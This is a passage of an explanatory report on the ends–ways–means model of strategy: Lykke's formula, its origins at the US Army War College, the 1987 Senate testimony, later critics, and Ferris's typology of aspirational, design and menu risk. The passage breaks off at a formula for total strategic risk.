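# The ends–ways–means model of strategy and its critics

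## Ends, ways and means: the basic terms

The ends–ways–means model divides a strategy into three parts. The ends are the objectives, the ways are the courses of action chosen to achieve them, and the means are the resources those actions use, such as people, money and equipment. Risk grows when the three do not match, as when a government sets large objectives but provides only enough resources for small ones. Arthur Lykke of the US Army War College gave the model its best-known form in 1989, and it became the usual way to define strategy in the US military.

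In *Joint Doctrine Note 2-19* (2019), the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of America's most senior military officers, reduce the model to four questions. These ask what the strategist wants (ends), how to get it (ways), with what resources (means), and at what risk. In the previous year's edition, *Joint Doctrine Note 1-18* (2018), they announced three questions but listed four. Risk has been treated in roughly this way throughout the model's history, as something attached to the three terms but not counted among them.

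The vocabulary is military in origin, but most people who talk about strategy today are not soldiers. Lyle's *Descriptions and Definitions of Strategy* includes a 1976 passage in which the historian Michael Howard observed that people now use the word "strategy" for gaining any objective, "from winning at bridge to selling soap". A civilian example can therefore illustrate the terms.

### One example, filled in

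Suppose a river runs through a town, and several children have drowned in it over the past ten summers. The council decides to teach the town's children to swim.

| Term | Meaning | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The broad aim that those in authority lay down, with the limits they put on pursuing it | End the drownings, but keep the river open to bathers |
| Ends | The objectives of the strategy | Every child can swim 200 metres by the age of eleven |
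| Ways | The courses of action that should reach the ends | Swimming lessons in school hours |
| Means | The resources that the ways use up or employ | The town pool on three mornings a week, two instructors, a bus, £60,000 a year |
| Strategy | Ends, ways and means taken together | Use school time and the pool to make a swimmer of every child |
| Plan | The strategy worked out into dates, places and named people | One class goes every Tuesday at nine, another every Thursday, and the caretaker drives the bus |
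| Tactics | How people handle each single task or encounter | An instructor coaxes a frightened child to put her face in the water |
| Risk | What could go wrong, above all where the parts do not match | Two instructors may be too few for all the children |

The council could have kept the same policy and chosen other ways, such as fencing the worst stretch of bank or paying lifeguards from June to September. The pool and the bus would then no longer have been among the means.

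Real cases are messier than the table, partly because the same thing can be a way for one person and an end for another. For the council, the lessons are a way. For the manager of the pool, keeping the building open and warm all winter is an end, with its own ways and means. Armed forces use this kind of nesting. In the Joint Chiefs' account, the president's National Security Strategy supplies the ends, the Secretary of Defense translates them into defence objectives, and military strategy takes some of those objectives as its own ends. Milevski (2020) rejects the last step in *Enunciating Strategy*, insisting that only the governing political goals, not purely military objectives, count as the ends of strategy.

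Policy and strategy differ mostly in who decides them. The Joint Chiefs define national policy as broad guidance that governments adopt in pursuit of national objectives, and they treat strategy as serving that policy. Webb (2019), in *Rethinking Strategy*, a thesis on Lykke's model by a US Army major, also says that rulers set the objectives and strategy serves them. Generals have not always liked this arrangement. Freedman (2018), in *The Meaning of Strategy, Part II*, describes an 1870 quarrel between Helmuth von Moltke, who ran the Prussian army's campaign in France, and the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck. Moltke accepted that policy sets a war's goals but wanted politicians to keep out of operations once it had begun. Bismarck replied that setting and limiting the goals remains a political task during the fighting. His practical concern was that other states might come to France's aid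 if the war dragged on. Bismarck had the stronger argument, since a government may need to change its goals as it learns more during a war.

A plan differs from a strategy mainly in detail. Webb quotes the 2017 American joint manual on planning, which defines planning as determining how to use capabilities "in time and space" to achieve objectives, with the words ends, ways and means in brackets beside the corresponding phrases. Without the phrase "in time and space", this would be a definition of strategy. Some theorists do not make the distinction at all. J. C. Wylie, an American admiral whose 1967 definition Lyle includes, called strategy "a plan of action designed in order to achieve some end".

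Tactics has been the hardest term to define. Around 1800 the Prussian writer Dietrich von Bülow defined strategy as movements out of the enemy's view and tactics as movements within it. Freedman shows that British officers repeated versions of this distinction for most of the nineteenth century without much conviction. John Mitchell, a retired major-general, complained in 1838 that no two writers agreed on what either word meant, and in 1856 Patrick McDougall of the Royal Military College judged the division arbitrary but kept it. Modern armies have since added a level between the two, called operations, which covers the conduct of whole campaigns.

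### Two-part definitions: Clausewitz and Liddell Hart

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose unfinished book *On War* was published after he died in 1831, found Bülow's line between tactics and strategy arbitrary and distinguished the two by purpose instead. He defined tactics as the theory of the use of military forces in combat, and strategy as "the theory of the use of combats for the object of the war". Later in the book he comes closer to the modern wording, writing that strategy employs the battle as the means towards the object of the war. His definition has two parts, with battle as the means and the object of the war as the end.

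Clausewitz had defined strategy by its means, battle, since his early twenties. Stoker (2016), in *What's in a Name?*, traces this view to a manuscript of 1804, in which Clausewitz compared the role of fighting in strategy to that of hard money in currency exchange. Stoker also cites his lectures of 1810 to 1812, in which Clausewitz reasoned that the purposes of a war are too many to list, whereas battle is one thing, and a war without it is no longer a war. Under this definition, the strategist decides when, where and with what forces to offer battle. Stoker points out that much of this would now be called operations.

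Clausewitz also cared about the fit between ends and means. His example was Frederick the Great, king of Prussia, in the campaign of 1760. Frederick wanted to keep the province of Silesia, a large object for a small state. Critics admired his marches around the Austrian flank, but Clausewitz admired him for doing just enough to achieve that object and attempting nothing beyond his powers.

Basil Liddell Hart, a British captain turned military writer, had served on the Western Front in the First World War and wanted a definition of strategy that did not lead straight to another such battlefield. Freedman recounts that in a 1929 book Liddell Hart rejected Clausewitz's definition because it took the necessity of battle for granted. He preferred a phrase that he attributed to Moltke, about adapting the means at a general's disposal to the object, and based his own definition on it. The later,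 much-quoted version defines strategy as the art of "distributing and applying military means to fulfill the ends of ...".

The charge against Clausewitz is a little unfair, because he counted a battle that one side merely offers as a real one if it has effects. If a detachment cuts off a retreating enemy and the enemy surrenders without a shot, the prospect of combat has caused the surrender. But Liddell Hart changed both halves of the definition, and both changes lasted. The means are now armed forces in general, whatever they do, and the end lies outside the war, in policy. In a 1970 essay, Howard judged Liddell Hart's definition "as good as any, and better than most".

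Neither man proposed a model with three parts. Webb objects that American manuals present ends, ways and means alongside quotations from Clausewitz, Liddell Hart, Moltke and Sun Tzu, as if thinkers from such different periods had agreed on what strategy is. He thinks the quotations give the model a pedigree it has not earned. The definitions support him at least to the extent that the older ones join only two things, and the word "means" did not stand for the same thing in all of them.

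### What the third term adds

While strategy meant arranging battles, nobody needed a separate word for the way, because battle was the only one. Liddell Hart's definition left the way open, since "distributing and applying" doesn't specify a method. An army can apply its forces by blockade, by occupying a province, by threatening to attack or by attacking. Freedman identifies the key shift as the acceptance that there were several ways to use armed force and that the best one depended on the political situation. When there are several ways, someone has to choose, and the term "ways" makes that choice explicit so that readers can question it.

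The idea appeared well before Lykke. According to Lyle's collection, George Meyers wrote in 1928 that strategy deals with "the means and ways to achieve our purpose". Business writers have defined strategy both with and without ways. An article at War on the Rocks, *Strategy*, quotes the historian of corporations Alfred Chandler, who defined strategy as setting long-term goals, adopting courses of action and allocating resources, which correspond to ends, ways and means. The same article quotes a definition by the Harvard economist Michael Porter that uses only ends and means.

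Some common phrases confuse these three terms. Milevski discusses three that people use as if they were of one kind: a strategy of targeted killing, a strategy of annihilation, and the "strategy of freedom" that George W. Bush announced in London in 2003. Targeted killing is a way and freedom is an end, but Milevski classes annihilation as an effect, a result that a commander hopes to have on the enemy and that the enemy may prevent. An official who announces a strategy of freedom has named a goal without saying what he will do to reach it.

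The third term also changes what "means" can cover. For Clausewitz the means was fighting, which is an activity. Lykke moved the activity into ways and left means as resources: manpower, materiel, money, forces and logistics. Milevski argues that treating resources as the means leads planners to think that resources cause the result, when the result comes from what somebody does with them. He prefers the term "power", for resources together with the organisation, training and doctrine that make them usable. In the town, neither £60,000 nor an empty pool teaches anyone to swim. A council that announced a larger budget as its strategy for water safety would be making the mistake Milevski describes, because it would not have said how it would use the money.

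Some theorists hold that strategy is only the ways, with policy supplying the ends and tactics the means. Others, including Lykke and the Joint Chiefs, use the word for the whole relation among the three, and this report does the same from here on.

### Doctrine and the need for one definition

The US Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, teaches officers whom the Army expects to take on its most senior posts, so its teaching on strategy reaches a large share of the people who will later write strategies. Doctrine, the officially approved guidance by which armed forces plan and fight, reaches everyone else. Joint doctrine covers the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines together. Joint publications are authoritative, but a doctrine note is a preliminary document that may not represent a consensus, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Notes and Guides* page explains, so the four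 questions of 2019 are not binding. The same three terms do appear in authoritative manuals, including the joint planning manual of 2017 and an Army field manual of 2010.

The American armed forces need an agreed definition of strategy, unlike a small firm whose five directors can ask one another what they mean. An Army colonel may draft a document with naval and air officers she has never met, for a commander on another continent, and hand the job to a successor two years later. If she uses "means" for ships and troops, and a reader takes it for fighting, the two will disagree about whether the strategy has enough means. In the foreword to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 1*, General Henry Shelton, then chairman, tied the effective use of the armed forces to a doctrine "universally understood and practiced". The British naval theorist Julian Corbett had earlier argued, in a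 line Milevski quotes, that a chief's words "must have the same meaning for all".

It is harder to show how much doctrine shapes what officers think. Webb assumes that officers bring their own intuition, schooling and experience to a problem, and that doctrine roughly reflects the average. A shared vocabulary also does not win wars by itself. Clausewitz thought that any theory should first clarify its terms, but he admitted that it would be pedantic to expect a theoretical distinction to have direct effects on the battlefield. Milevski says much the same of his own proposals.

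American doctrine has not settled on a single definition. The Defense Department's official dictionary calls strategy "a prudent idea or set of ideas" for employing the instruments of national power to achieve objectives. The National War College's *A National Security Strategy Primer* (2018) adopts that wording after noting that a wide variety of other definitions exist. The definition is closer to Liddell Hart's than to Lykke's because it names only instruments and objectives, leaving the ways implied by the verb "employing". The Joint Chiefs' 2019 note includes both this definition and the four questions on its opening page.

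On that page the Joint Chiefs call ends, ways and means the basic construct of modern strategy, but add that the model alone "is inadequate to turn ideas into action". The town example shows what might be missing. The council can fill in every row of the table and match the number of instructors to the number of children, and a good swimmer can still drown in cold water and a strong current, because nobody had to write down why lessons in a warm pool should prevent drownings in a river. Some later writers want strategists to state that reason separately, as a theory of success. A defender of the model can answer that nobody sensibly chooses a way without already having asked why it should work. The two sides disagree about whether naming and balancing three elements produces a strategy or only describes one that somebody has already thought of.

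## 1976 to 1989: Arthur Lykke's formula and its first critics

Arthur Lykke made the model as a teaching aid for colonels who had six weeks to learn military strategy. He had graduated from West Point in 1954 and served in the field artillery, commanding a battalion in Vietnam and Cambodia. Later, while he worked at the headquarters of American forces in the Pacific, the Army left him off its list of colonels chosen for command, so he could expect no further promotion. He decided to spend his last years of service teaching at the War College. He recalled in the podcast *Lykke's Little Three-Legged Stool (Part I)* (Lykke, Duckenfield and Whitt, 2020) that a visiting major from the personnel office turned him down because the college took only "top files". A West Point classmate who worked there put in a word with Colonel Harry Ball, head of the strategy department, and Lykke arrived in the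 summer of 1976 as a specialist on Asia and the Pacific.

A few weeks later Ball asked him to become director of military strategy, and added that the commandant wanted a book on the subject. Lykke was an odd choice because he had no training in history or theory and had never taken the War College's course, since the Army had accepted a Stanford fellowship in its place. Webb, who interviewed him in 2019, writes that Ball wanted him to rethink how the college taught strategy. Lykke sat in on classes and read whatever the library had, from Sun Tzu to Liddell Hart. The more he read, the less he believed he could condense it into a short course.

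Lykke came to the problem of defining strategy by listening to visiting lecturers. Admirals told the students that the country needed a maritime strategy, which meant 600 ships. A few weeks later, a Marine general said that there was also an amphibious strategy, which needed its own ships. Lykke had expected senior officers to mean the same thing by strategy, but he told Ball that they did not share even a basic definition. In the terms he later adopted, these speakers had mostly been talking about means.

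Lykke said that the solution came to him in a dream, at about two in the morning, as two pictures. One showed a three-legged stool labeled "military strategy", with an American eagle representing national security on its seat. The legs were objectives, concepts and resources. In the other, someone had sawn off part of the resources leg, so the stool tilted and the eagle was about to slide off. Lykke got up and sketched it. He later relabeled the legs ends, ways and means, because his father, a teacher, had always told him to make a subject as simple as he could.

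The story rests on Lykke's memory four decades later. He said that "objectives", "concepts" and "resources" were already in common use at the college when he dreamed of them, which is easy to believe because it makes him less original. If so, his own contribution was the stool and the plainer words, and his colleagues already taught, or at least talked about, the division into three.

### Resistance at Carlisle and two rejections

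The college's historians disliked the stool. The director of the Military History Institute, the Army's historical centre at Carlisle, told the commandant, Major General Jack Merritt, that the college was teaching strategy the wrong way and should teach it in historical sequence. By Lykke's account, Merritt called a meeting, let the director talk at length, and looked at Lykke, who slowly shook his head. Merritt then announced that the college would teach strategy "Art's way".

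Lykke thought students must know what strategy is, and what its parts are, before they study past wars. The historians had a point, though, because a student who learns the three parts first will probably find them in every war and author he studies afterwards, whether or not they are there. Merritt used his rank to settle the dispute, so nobody at Carlisle had to answer the objection.

Lykke had more trouble publishing the model than teaching it. Around 1981 two Army journals rejected his article on it, "Towards an Understanding of Military Strategy". According to Lykke, the editors of *Parameters*, the War College's own journal, did not accept the model and thought he had no established expertise in strategy, though they had previously published his work on Asia. *Military Review*, the journal of the staff college at Fort Leavenworth, turned the article down in March 1981, as its editors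 admitted in a note when they reprinted it in 1997. Lykke said that the editor at the time thought strategy an unsuitable subject for students at the Army's senior tactical school. If he remembered correctly, only *Parameters* objected to the model itself.

Webb gives three reasons why the model survived at Carlisle anyway. Lykke edited the course reader and put his own article in it. He stayed on as a civilian professor after he retired from the Army in 1984, while students, faculty and commandants came and went. He also had a short, well-rehearsed slide briefing that he could give to anybody at an hour's notice.

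### The Senate hearing of 13 January 1987

Lykke's briefing took him to Washington. Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat who had just become chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, planned a long series of hearings on whether the Reagan administration had a coherent military strategy. Late in 1986 he sent an aide, Arnold Punaro, to Carlisle. The college gave Punaro its usual talks on its curriculum and history, but he wanted to hear about strategy, so the dean phoned Lykke at home during lunch. Lykke spoke for about fifteen minutes, and Punaro questioned him for about an hour.

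The invitation to testify worried the Army. General Maxwell Thurman, the vice chief of staff, wanted to know why a senator should ask Lykke about strategy. Lykke promised to offer a definition and to avoid discussing current strategy and policy.

Nunn called 32 witnesses in 16 panels over nearly four months. Lykke appeared early, the day after Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, and right after Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former national security adviser. He spoke first on a panel of four, one from each service's senior college and one from the National Defense University. Nunn asked them how senators should think about strategy, why administrations of both parties had paid it so little attention, and how to turn strategic concepts into spending priorities.

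Lykke answered with his slides, starting with the national interest and the elements of national power, which he listed as political, economic, technological, military and socio-psychological. He then showed the same list under the heading of national strategy and remarked that he had changed only one word. Nunn interrupted to check that Lykke meant military strategy to be one component of a broader national strategy. Lykke said yes, and agreed that others called the broader one grand strategy. He gave no reason why each kind of power should have its own strategy, and the changed heading alone does not show that it should.

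He then applied the three elements to military strategy. Ends were military objectives, such as deterring war and defending American territory. Ways were military strategic concepts, such as forward defence (stationing troops abroad, close to where an enemy would attack), strategic reserves and shows of force. Means were general purpose and nuclear forces, reserves, allied forces, manpower, materiel and money. He told the committee that the scheme worked for any type of strategy.

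The other three panellists disagreed with him, each on different grounds. Robert Wood, a dean at the Naval War College, accepted that linking objectives, concepts and means was central to the work. But he thought Lykke's account began too late, because the military does not receive ready-made ends from policy, which is a mixture of interests, values and assumptions. He also found concepts such as forward defence too general to be very useful, and wanted strategists to prepare a range of campaign options for different situations and revise them as things changed. Wood seems to have been asking for more ways, worked out in more detail, which a supporter of the model could accept without giving up any part of it. Webb, however, reads this criticism as a denial that ways are a component of strategy.

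Dennis Drew, an Air Force colonel who directed the Airpower Research Institute at Air University, said that Lykke had left out the nature of the war, which affects ends, ways and means all at once. In a revolutionary war, political and economic measures have to work together with military ones right down to the battlefield, and the troops may need special training and different equipment. For nuclear war, planners have no data on which ways lead to which ends, because no two countries have ever exchanged nuclear strikes. Drew thought the model was useful up to a point but too simple.

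That is a stronger objection than Wood's. A planner could fill in all three elements correctly for a war against Soviet tank divisions and then find himself fighting guerrillas, and nothing in the model would have prompted him to ask what kind of war he was in. Drew and Snow's textbook *Making Strategy* (1988) fits this objection, since it gives insurgent war and nuclear war separate chapters. They present strategy as a five-step process, from national security objectives through grand, military and operational strategy to tactics. They also describe making strategy as largely an exercise in managing and reducing risk, so Drew's view of risk was close to Lykke's.

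Greg Foster, a senior fellow at the National Defense University, rejected the whole approach. He denied that people in national security agreed on what strategy was, and he classed Lykke among the "traditionalists", who treat strategy as a mere instrument of policy. He argued that in the modern era only grand strategy, which directs all of a nation's power together, deserved to be called strategy. He also feared that if strategy meant no more than matching forces to military objectives, the senators would soon return to arguing over individual programmes, which Nunn had called the hearings to avoid. Lykke had made much the same complaint about the admirals and their 600 ships, but he concluded that officers needed a common definition of military strategy, while Foster concluded that military strategy was too narrow a subject to define on its own.

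The three all believed that Lykke had made strategy too simple and that objectives shift during a war. Webb concludes that they also all refused to separate military from national strategy, but this is doubtful for Drew. His textbook makes "Developing Military Strategy" a separate step after grand strategy, and Foster put Drew and Wood among the traditionalists along with Lykke.

Accounts of the discussion afterwards conflict. Webb writes that Lykke stayed silent during the senators' questions, partly because of his promise to the Army and partly because he was uncomfortable without his slides. Lykke remembered that Nunn asked him about the biggest obstacle to a national military strategy, and that he replied that each service had its own and they needed to agree on one. Webb's thesis gives some support to Lykke's version. It quotes him as saying late in the hearing that the Goldwater–Nichols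 Act of 1986, which required a national military strategy, was a "big help", and it cites the same page of the record on which Nunn put two questions to the whole panel. So Lykke probably did speak, though not much.

None of the thirteen panels that followed used the model. Lykke still benefited, because he could now say that he had testified to the Senate as an expert on strategy. He mentioned the testimony in his biography in the 1989 edition of the course reader.

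### The *Military Review* article of May 1989

*Military Review* published the article as its cover story eight years after rejecting it. Lykke had changed little except the title, which was now "Defining Military Strategy". The cover showed the model as a Greek temple. Inside, Henry Gole, who had taught at Carlisle, praised Lykke for reducing turgid commentaries to a "back-of-the-envelope outline" that let people begin to think about strategy in an orderly way.

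Lykke's definition is a sum: strategy equals ends plus ways plus means.

| Element | In general | In military strategy | Lykke's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends | The objectives one strives for | Military objectives | Deter war; defend US territory |
| Ways | Courses of action | Military strategic concepts, or methods of applying force | Forward defence; collective security; security assistance |
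| Means | The instruments that can achieve an end | Military resources, which determine capabilities | General purpose, nuclear, reserve and allied forces; manpower, materiel, money |

The article covers only military strategy, so everything in the third column is military. In Lykke's scheme, political leaders give guidance, the military turns it into "feasible, doable military objectives", and strategy starts from those objectives. This is convenient for a planning staff, but governments also use their forces for purposes that aren't military. If a president tells an air force to feed a blockaded city, it is hard to see which military objective that becomes. Webb notes that most of the classical writers on strategy, who thought of force as serving political purposes, would have found the restriction strange.

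Lykke also gives very little support for his claim that the scheme fits any strategy. He showed the committee no economic or political strategy set out as ends, ways and means, and his written statement, a draft of this article, had none either. He was probably right that non-military strategies can be set out this way, as the example of the council and its swimming lessons in the previous section shows. But the terms are so general that fitting them to a case shows little about whether they help anyone decide what to do.

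The term "ways" distinguishes Lykke from Liddell Hart, but it is the least clear of Lykke's three terms. In a few pages he describes ways as courses of action, as methods of applying force, as the examination of courses of action and as strategic concepts. Webb objects that these are different things. A commander chooses a course of action after weighing a particular situation, whereas a strategic concept such as forward defence is a general approach that armies already know. Lykke does not say who develops such concepts or how to recognise a good one. He notes that a strategist may combine several, for instance forward basing with strategic reserves, acting alone or with allies, but he does not explain how to choose the combination.

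Lykke had also told the senators that some people call each of these concepts a strategy, but he did not discuss the point further. If those people are right, the formula is circular, because one of the three parts of a strategy is itself a strategy. He could have avoided this by using the word only for the whole, as doctrine writers later did, but he would still have needed to explain how the whole differs from a well-described way.

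In the same issue, Colonel Michael Andrews showed the conditions under which Lykke's scheme works best. He invented a council of war, called by Lincoln soon after the defeat at Bull Run, in which the president and his advisers settle on definite military objectives and the generals then plan to meet them. Wood, Drew and Foster had all doubted that real governments fix their objectives so neatly, or keep to them.

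### The sum and the stool

The article contains two inconsistent models of strategy, the sum and a simplified version of the stool, and Webb points out that Lykke never explains the difference. To illustrate it, suppose we give the town council's ends, ways and means invented scores from zero to ten, where a high score for ends means an ambitious objective.

| Case | Ends, ways, means | Sum | Stool |
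|---|---|---|---|
| All three match | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | Level |
| No way chosen | 5, 0, 5 | 10 | Falls over |
| Budget doubled, nothing else changed | 5, 5, 10 | 20 | Tilts |
| Objective doubled, nothing else changed | 10, 5, 5 | 20 | Tilts |
| All three tiny | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | Level |

If strategy is the sum of ends, ways and means, a council with an objective and a budget but no idea what to do still gets a positive score. Lykke's image of a three-legged stool gives the more sensible result that the council has no strategy. Under the sum, the council also scores higher if it promises twice as much with the same pool and the same two instructors, although this makes it more likely to fail. And because the terms are interchangeable, extra money makes up for a vague method. Richard Berkebile, whom Webb quotes, adds that the formula obscures how much each term contributes.

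Multiplying the scores would fix only part of this problem. A missing element would correctly reduce the product to zero, but doubling the objective alone would still raise it from 125 to 250.

Lykke may not have meant the plus signs as arithmetic. People say that bread is flour plus water plus yeast without implying that leaving out the yeast would still produce part of a loaf. If the formula is likewise a list of ingredients, most of the objections to it no longer apply. But a list doesn't give proportions, so Lykke explained how the elements relate only through his image of a stool. He also used the stool to represent risk, as the tilt caused by legs of unequal length.

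A strategy can fail even when the stool is level, because the stool's balance depends only on the relative lengths of its legs. In the last row of the table, the council wants to teach four children in one afternoon with one volunteer, which keeps the stool level but doesn't stop the drownings. Webb's main complaint about both models is that neither includes achieving the objective, which he argues is the purpose of a strategy. Clausewitz had warned against considering the means of war in isolation from their purpose, and Webb thinks a strategist who aims at internal balance runs that risk.

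Lykke's drawing partly answers this because it includes the strategy's purpose. The military objectives are one of the legs, and national security rests on the seat, so the strategy fails if national security falls. But in the drawing, only a mismatch among the legs can make it fall. A general whose objectives, methods and troops match can still lose if his method does not have the effect he expected, or if reaching the objective does nothing for national security. It is reasonable to require balance before trying a strategy, but Lykke gave his students no second test for whether it would work.

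In Lykke, Duckenfield and Whitt (2020), *Lykke's Little Three-Legged Stool (Part 2)*, the other half of the podcast interview, Lykke said he had never meant the stool as the "be-all and end-all", and reminded his hosts that his article had been called "Toward an Understanding of Military Strategy". That was the title that two journals rejected. The article that made the model known to the Army at large was called "Defining Military Strategy", a title Lykke chose because he thought it clearer for the readers of *Military Review*. He also argued that a model the college had used for almost forty years couldn't be all that bad, and that students remembered it. They do remember it, which is a real merit in a teaching aid but weaker evidence that the model is correct.

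Webb concludes that the model suits mainly military problems in which the concepts are familiar and the forces already exist. The war in Europe that the Army was preparing to fight in the 1980s was such a problem. He also argues that the model spread because of Lykke's position and the mood of the decade, not because it was sound. The history supports the claim that Lykke's position and the mood of the decade helped, but it can't settle whether the model's soundness did too, since even a sound idea would have needed an editor, a briefing and some luck to spread.

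### The appeal to Maxwell Taylor

Lykke knew that a retired colonel with no academic standing in the subject needed support, so at the hearing he quoted what he called some "big hitters". One of his slides quoted Lykke himself, with the line "What's he know?" under his name. The others quoted four better-known men. Herman Kahn, a theorist of nuclear war, divided strategy into objectives, tactics and means. Henry Eccles, an admiral who taught for years at the Naval War College, listed objectives, a scheme or plan, and physical means. General Andrew Goodpaster, who had commanded NATO's forces, described strategy as what to do, how to do it and what to do it with. General Maxwell Taylor, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, used Lykke's own three words.

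Webb objects that Lykke gave no sources for the quotations and that the terms differ too much to count as agreement. He is too strict about the terms, because Goodpaster's three questions amount to ends, ways and means, and Eccles comes close. Webb has a stronger case about how the parts relate. Kahn thought they formed a "complex", Eccles thought they were interwoven, and Goodpaster said only that strategy covers them, but none of the three described a balance. At the hearing, Foster quoted a different passage, in which Eccles defined strategy as the comprehensive direction of power to control situations and areas. That definition is closer to Foster's grand strategy than to Lykke's stool.

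Taylor mattered most. In the 1989 article, Lykke credits him with describing strategy as ends, ways and means in a 1981 talk at the War College. Later writers repeated this as fact. For example, an article on air power in the online journal The Strategy Bridge reports that Taylor told a class of officers at Carlisle in 1981 that strategy was the sum of the three.

Webb searched the college's archives for the talk and found no trace of it. Even a guest who spoke to a small class usually left behind letters, an invitation, an itinerary, the name of an escort officer, a seating plan for the meal and a copy of the thank-you note. Taylor, a retired four-star general and former ambassador, should have left more. The college has a transcript of a speech he gave there in 1970, but nothing for 1981. In 2019 Webb asked Lykke about the visit, but Lykke couldn't remember it.

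The gap in the files is weaker evidence against the talk than it seems, however. The box that Webb cites runs from December 1978 to 5 June 1981, the end of an academic year, and the archivists found no other boxes of the kind. Papers from a visit in the autumn of 1981 would have gone into a later box. The timing of Lykke's article also slightly supports his account. He first published it in the 1982 course reader, and Webb, comparing that version with the 1989 one, lists two minor differences, neither of which concerns Taylor. Lykke was therefore probably crediting Taylor with the phrase within a year or so of the supposed talk, in a book for the school where he said it took place. Some of his colleagues would have known if it had not. It seems more likely than not that Taylor said something of the kind at Carlisle, though nobody can now check his words.

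Taylor may not have meant what Lykke meant. At the hearing Lykke also reported that someone had once asked Taylor if military strategy had been hard to make during the Cuban missile crisis. Taylor said no, because the objectives were clear and "the rest was just ways and means". Here Taylor grouped ways and means together, opposite objectives, and Webb finds the same two-sided balance throughout his books. Taylor also did not separate military strategy from non-military concerns. He told the War College in 1970 that President Kennedy, after the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs, had asked the Joint Chiefs to include non-military considerations in their advice. Of the sixty programmes he oversaw as ambassador in Vietnam, he counted only nineteen as military.

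Lykke gave two accounts of where the three words came from. In print he credited Taylor. In the podcast by Lykke and colleagues he did not mention Taylor, and said he had replaced "objectives", "concepts" and "resources" with the three words because of his father's principle of simplicity. Both accounts could be true, since he could have heard the words from a general and adopted them because they were short. Even if Taylor used exactly those words in 1981, he was naming the parts of a strategy. The claim that the three must balance, and that the danger comes from imbalance, seems to be Lykke's own, as it appears in nothing else that Taylor is known to have said or written.

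## 1989 to 2010: risk as imbalance and how planners restore balance

Lykke defined risk as the tilt of his stool. He wrote that a country may be in trouble if its military resources do not suit its strategic concepts or commitments, and that "the angle of tilt represents risk". He did not say how a planner could spot the tilt before the strategy failed, measure it, or reduce it.

Ferris (2010) wrote *Risk Management in Theatre Strategic and Operational Planning* for staff who plan operations across a whole theatre of war. He thought that Lykke's idea of risk was of little practical use to them as it stood, and he tried to supply what it lacked. Stephen Ferris was an American reserve officer who worked on logistics for the Joint Staff and held a chair of money, credit and banking at the University of Missouri. His article appeared in the summer issue of the Australian Army Journal. Its year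 is inferred from the first issue of the same volume, the Australian Army Research Centre's *Volume 7, Number 1, Autumn* (2010).

### Aspirational, design and menu risk

Ferris named a risk for each pair of the model's three legs. Aspirational risk is a mismatch between ends and means, design risk a mismatch between ends and ways, and menu risk a mismatch between ways and means. In his sentence about trouble, Lykke compares resources with concepts and with commitments, which covers menu and aspirational risk. That sentence does not mention a method that fails to suit the objective, so design risk is Ferris's main addition.

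Ferris considered aspirational risk the most common kind and thought it usually arose because the ends were too large. One of his examples, taken from the political scientist Jeffrey Taliaferro, is Japan in 1941. Japan wanted an empire that would make it economically self-sufficient, and advancing south for raw materials was bound to bring it into conflict with the United States and Britain. Its leaders knew that they could not win a long war and that any war would probably last several years, but they still pursued an objective that, by their own estimate, their resources could not support.

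Ferris illustrates design risk with the war between Athens and Sparta that began in 431 BC. Under Pericles, the Athenians refused battle on land, abandoned their farms, withdrew behind their walls and sent their fleet to raid the enemy's coast, expecting the Spartans to tire of the war. Ferris argues that Athens could win only by defeating Sparta on land, and he quotes the historian Donald Kagan, who called Pericles' strategy "a form of wishful thinking that failed".

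The Athenian mismatch differs in kind from the Japanese one. Anyone with the figures could see in 1941 that Japan was short of oil, steel and ships. Ferris claims that raids would not make the Spartans give up, not that Athens had too few ships to carry them out. No inventory could have settled that judgement about cause and effect. The word "imbalance" fits a shortage of resources more naturally than a method that does not work.

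Menu risk arises when a planner picks a way that requires more than the available means can provide, like a diner who orders the most expensive dish on the menu. After the First World War, France relied on alliances with states to the east of Germany. Honouring them would have required an army able to attack Germany, and Ferris, drawing on the Army historian Robert Doughty, writes that France had lost that ability by 1930. Ferris also gives planners a grid, adapted from a business school method, that compares the available resources with those a way requires.

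| | The way demands little | The way demands a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Means are plentiful** | No menu risk, so carry it out and look for new opportunities | Possible later, as in the battles of attrition on the Western Front in the First World War |
| **Means are scarce** | Possible if the demands grow. Israel relies on reservists, so it seeks short wars | Clear menu risk, as in the German offensive in the Ardennes in December 1944 |

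Which of the three labels applies depends on what the planner counts as an end. If the French alliances were a way of keeping the peace in Europe, France had menu risk. If protecting its eastern allies was itself an objective, the same shortage of troops counts as aspirational risk. The label matters because a planner who sees menu risk will look for a less demanding way to keep the peace, whereas one who sees aspirational risk will ask whether France should have promised so much.

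### Scoring ten factors

Ferris also proposes a way to measure aspirational risk. The planner lists actions that might narrow the gap between ends and means, such as scaling back an objective, taking longer over it, or borrowing resources from an ally. The planner then scores each action as likely (+1), uncertain (0) or unlikely (−1) and adds up the scores. With ten actions, a total of 7 to 10 means almost no risk, 3 to 6 low risk, −2 to 2 moderate risk, −3 to −6 high risk, and −7 to −10 a dangerous level of risk.

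The town council from the first section could score its swimming lessons like this.

| Possible action | Judgement | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Require 50 metres instead of 200 | Likely | +1 |
| Allow two more years | Likely | +1 |
| Teach the oldest children first | Likely | +1 |
| Leave the outlying farms until later | Likely | +1 |
| Move money from the parks budget | Likely | +1 |
| Borrow an instructor from the next town | Uncertain | 0 |
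| Persuade the swimming club to help | Uncertain | 0 |
| Draw on the council's emergency reserve | Uncertain | 0 |
| Win a national grant | Unlikely | −1 |
| Use the pool at a private school | Unlikely | −1 |
| **Total** | | **+3, low risk** |

If the parks committee wavers, so that the money from its budget becomes uncertain, the total drops to +2 and the risk becomes moderate.

The list is useful because it makes the council think about its options before it runs out of money. The total is much less useful, because it counts the remedies the planner expects to have, not the size of the gap between ends and means. A council that is one instructor short and has no remedies would score −10, "dangerous", while a council that needs ten new pools and can count on ten small donations would score +10. Every factor also has the same weight, so a national grant counts for no more than the loan of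 one instructor.

The minus points are odd too. Ferris says that an unlikely factor implies a wider gap, but a council that fails to win a new grant has the same budget as before, so a zero would fit better. He also reuses the factors that concern ends when he scores design risk, so a council that cuts its target from 200 metres to 50 gets credit for the cut under both kinds of risk.

### Testing the formula

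Ferris puts the three risks together in one equation, in which the Greek letter theta stands for total strategic risk:

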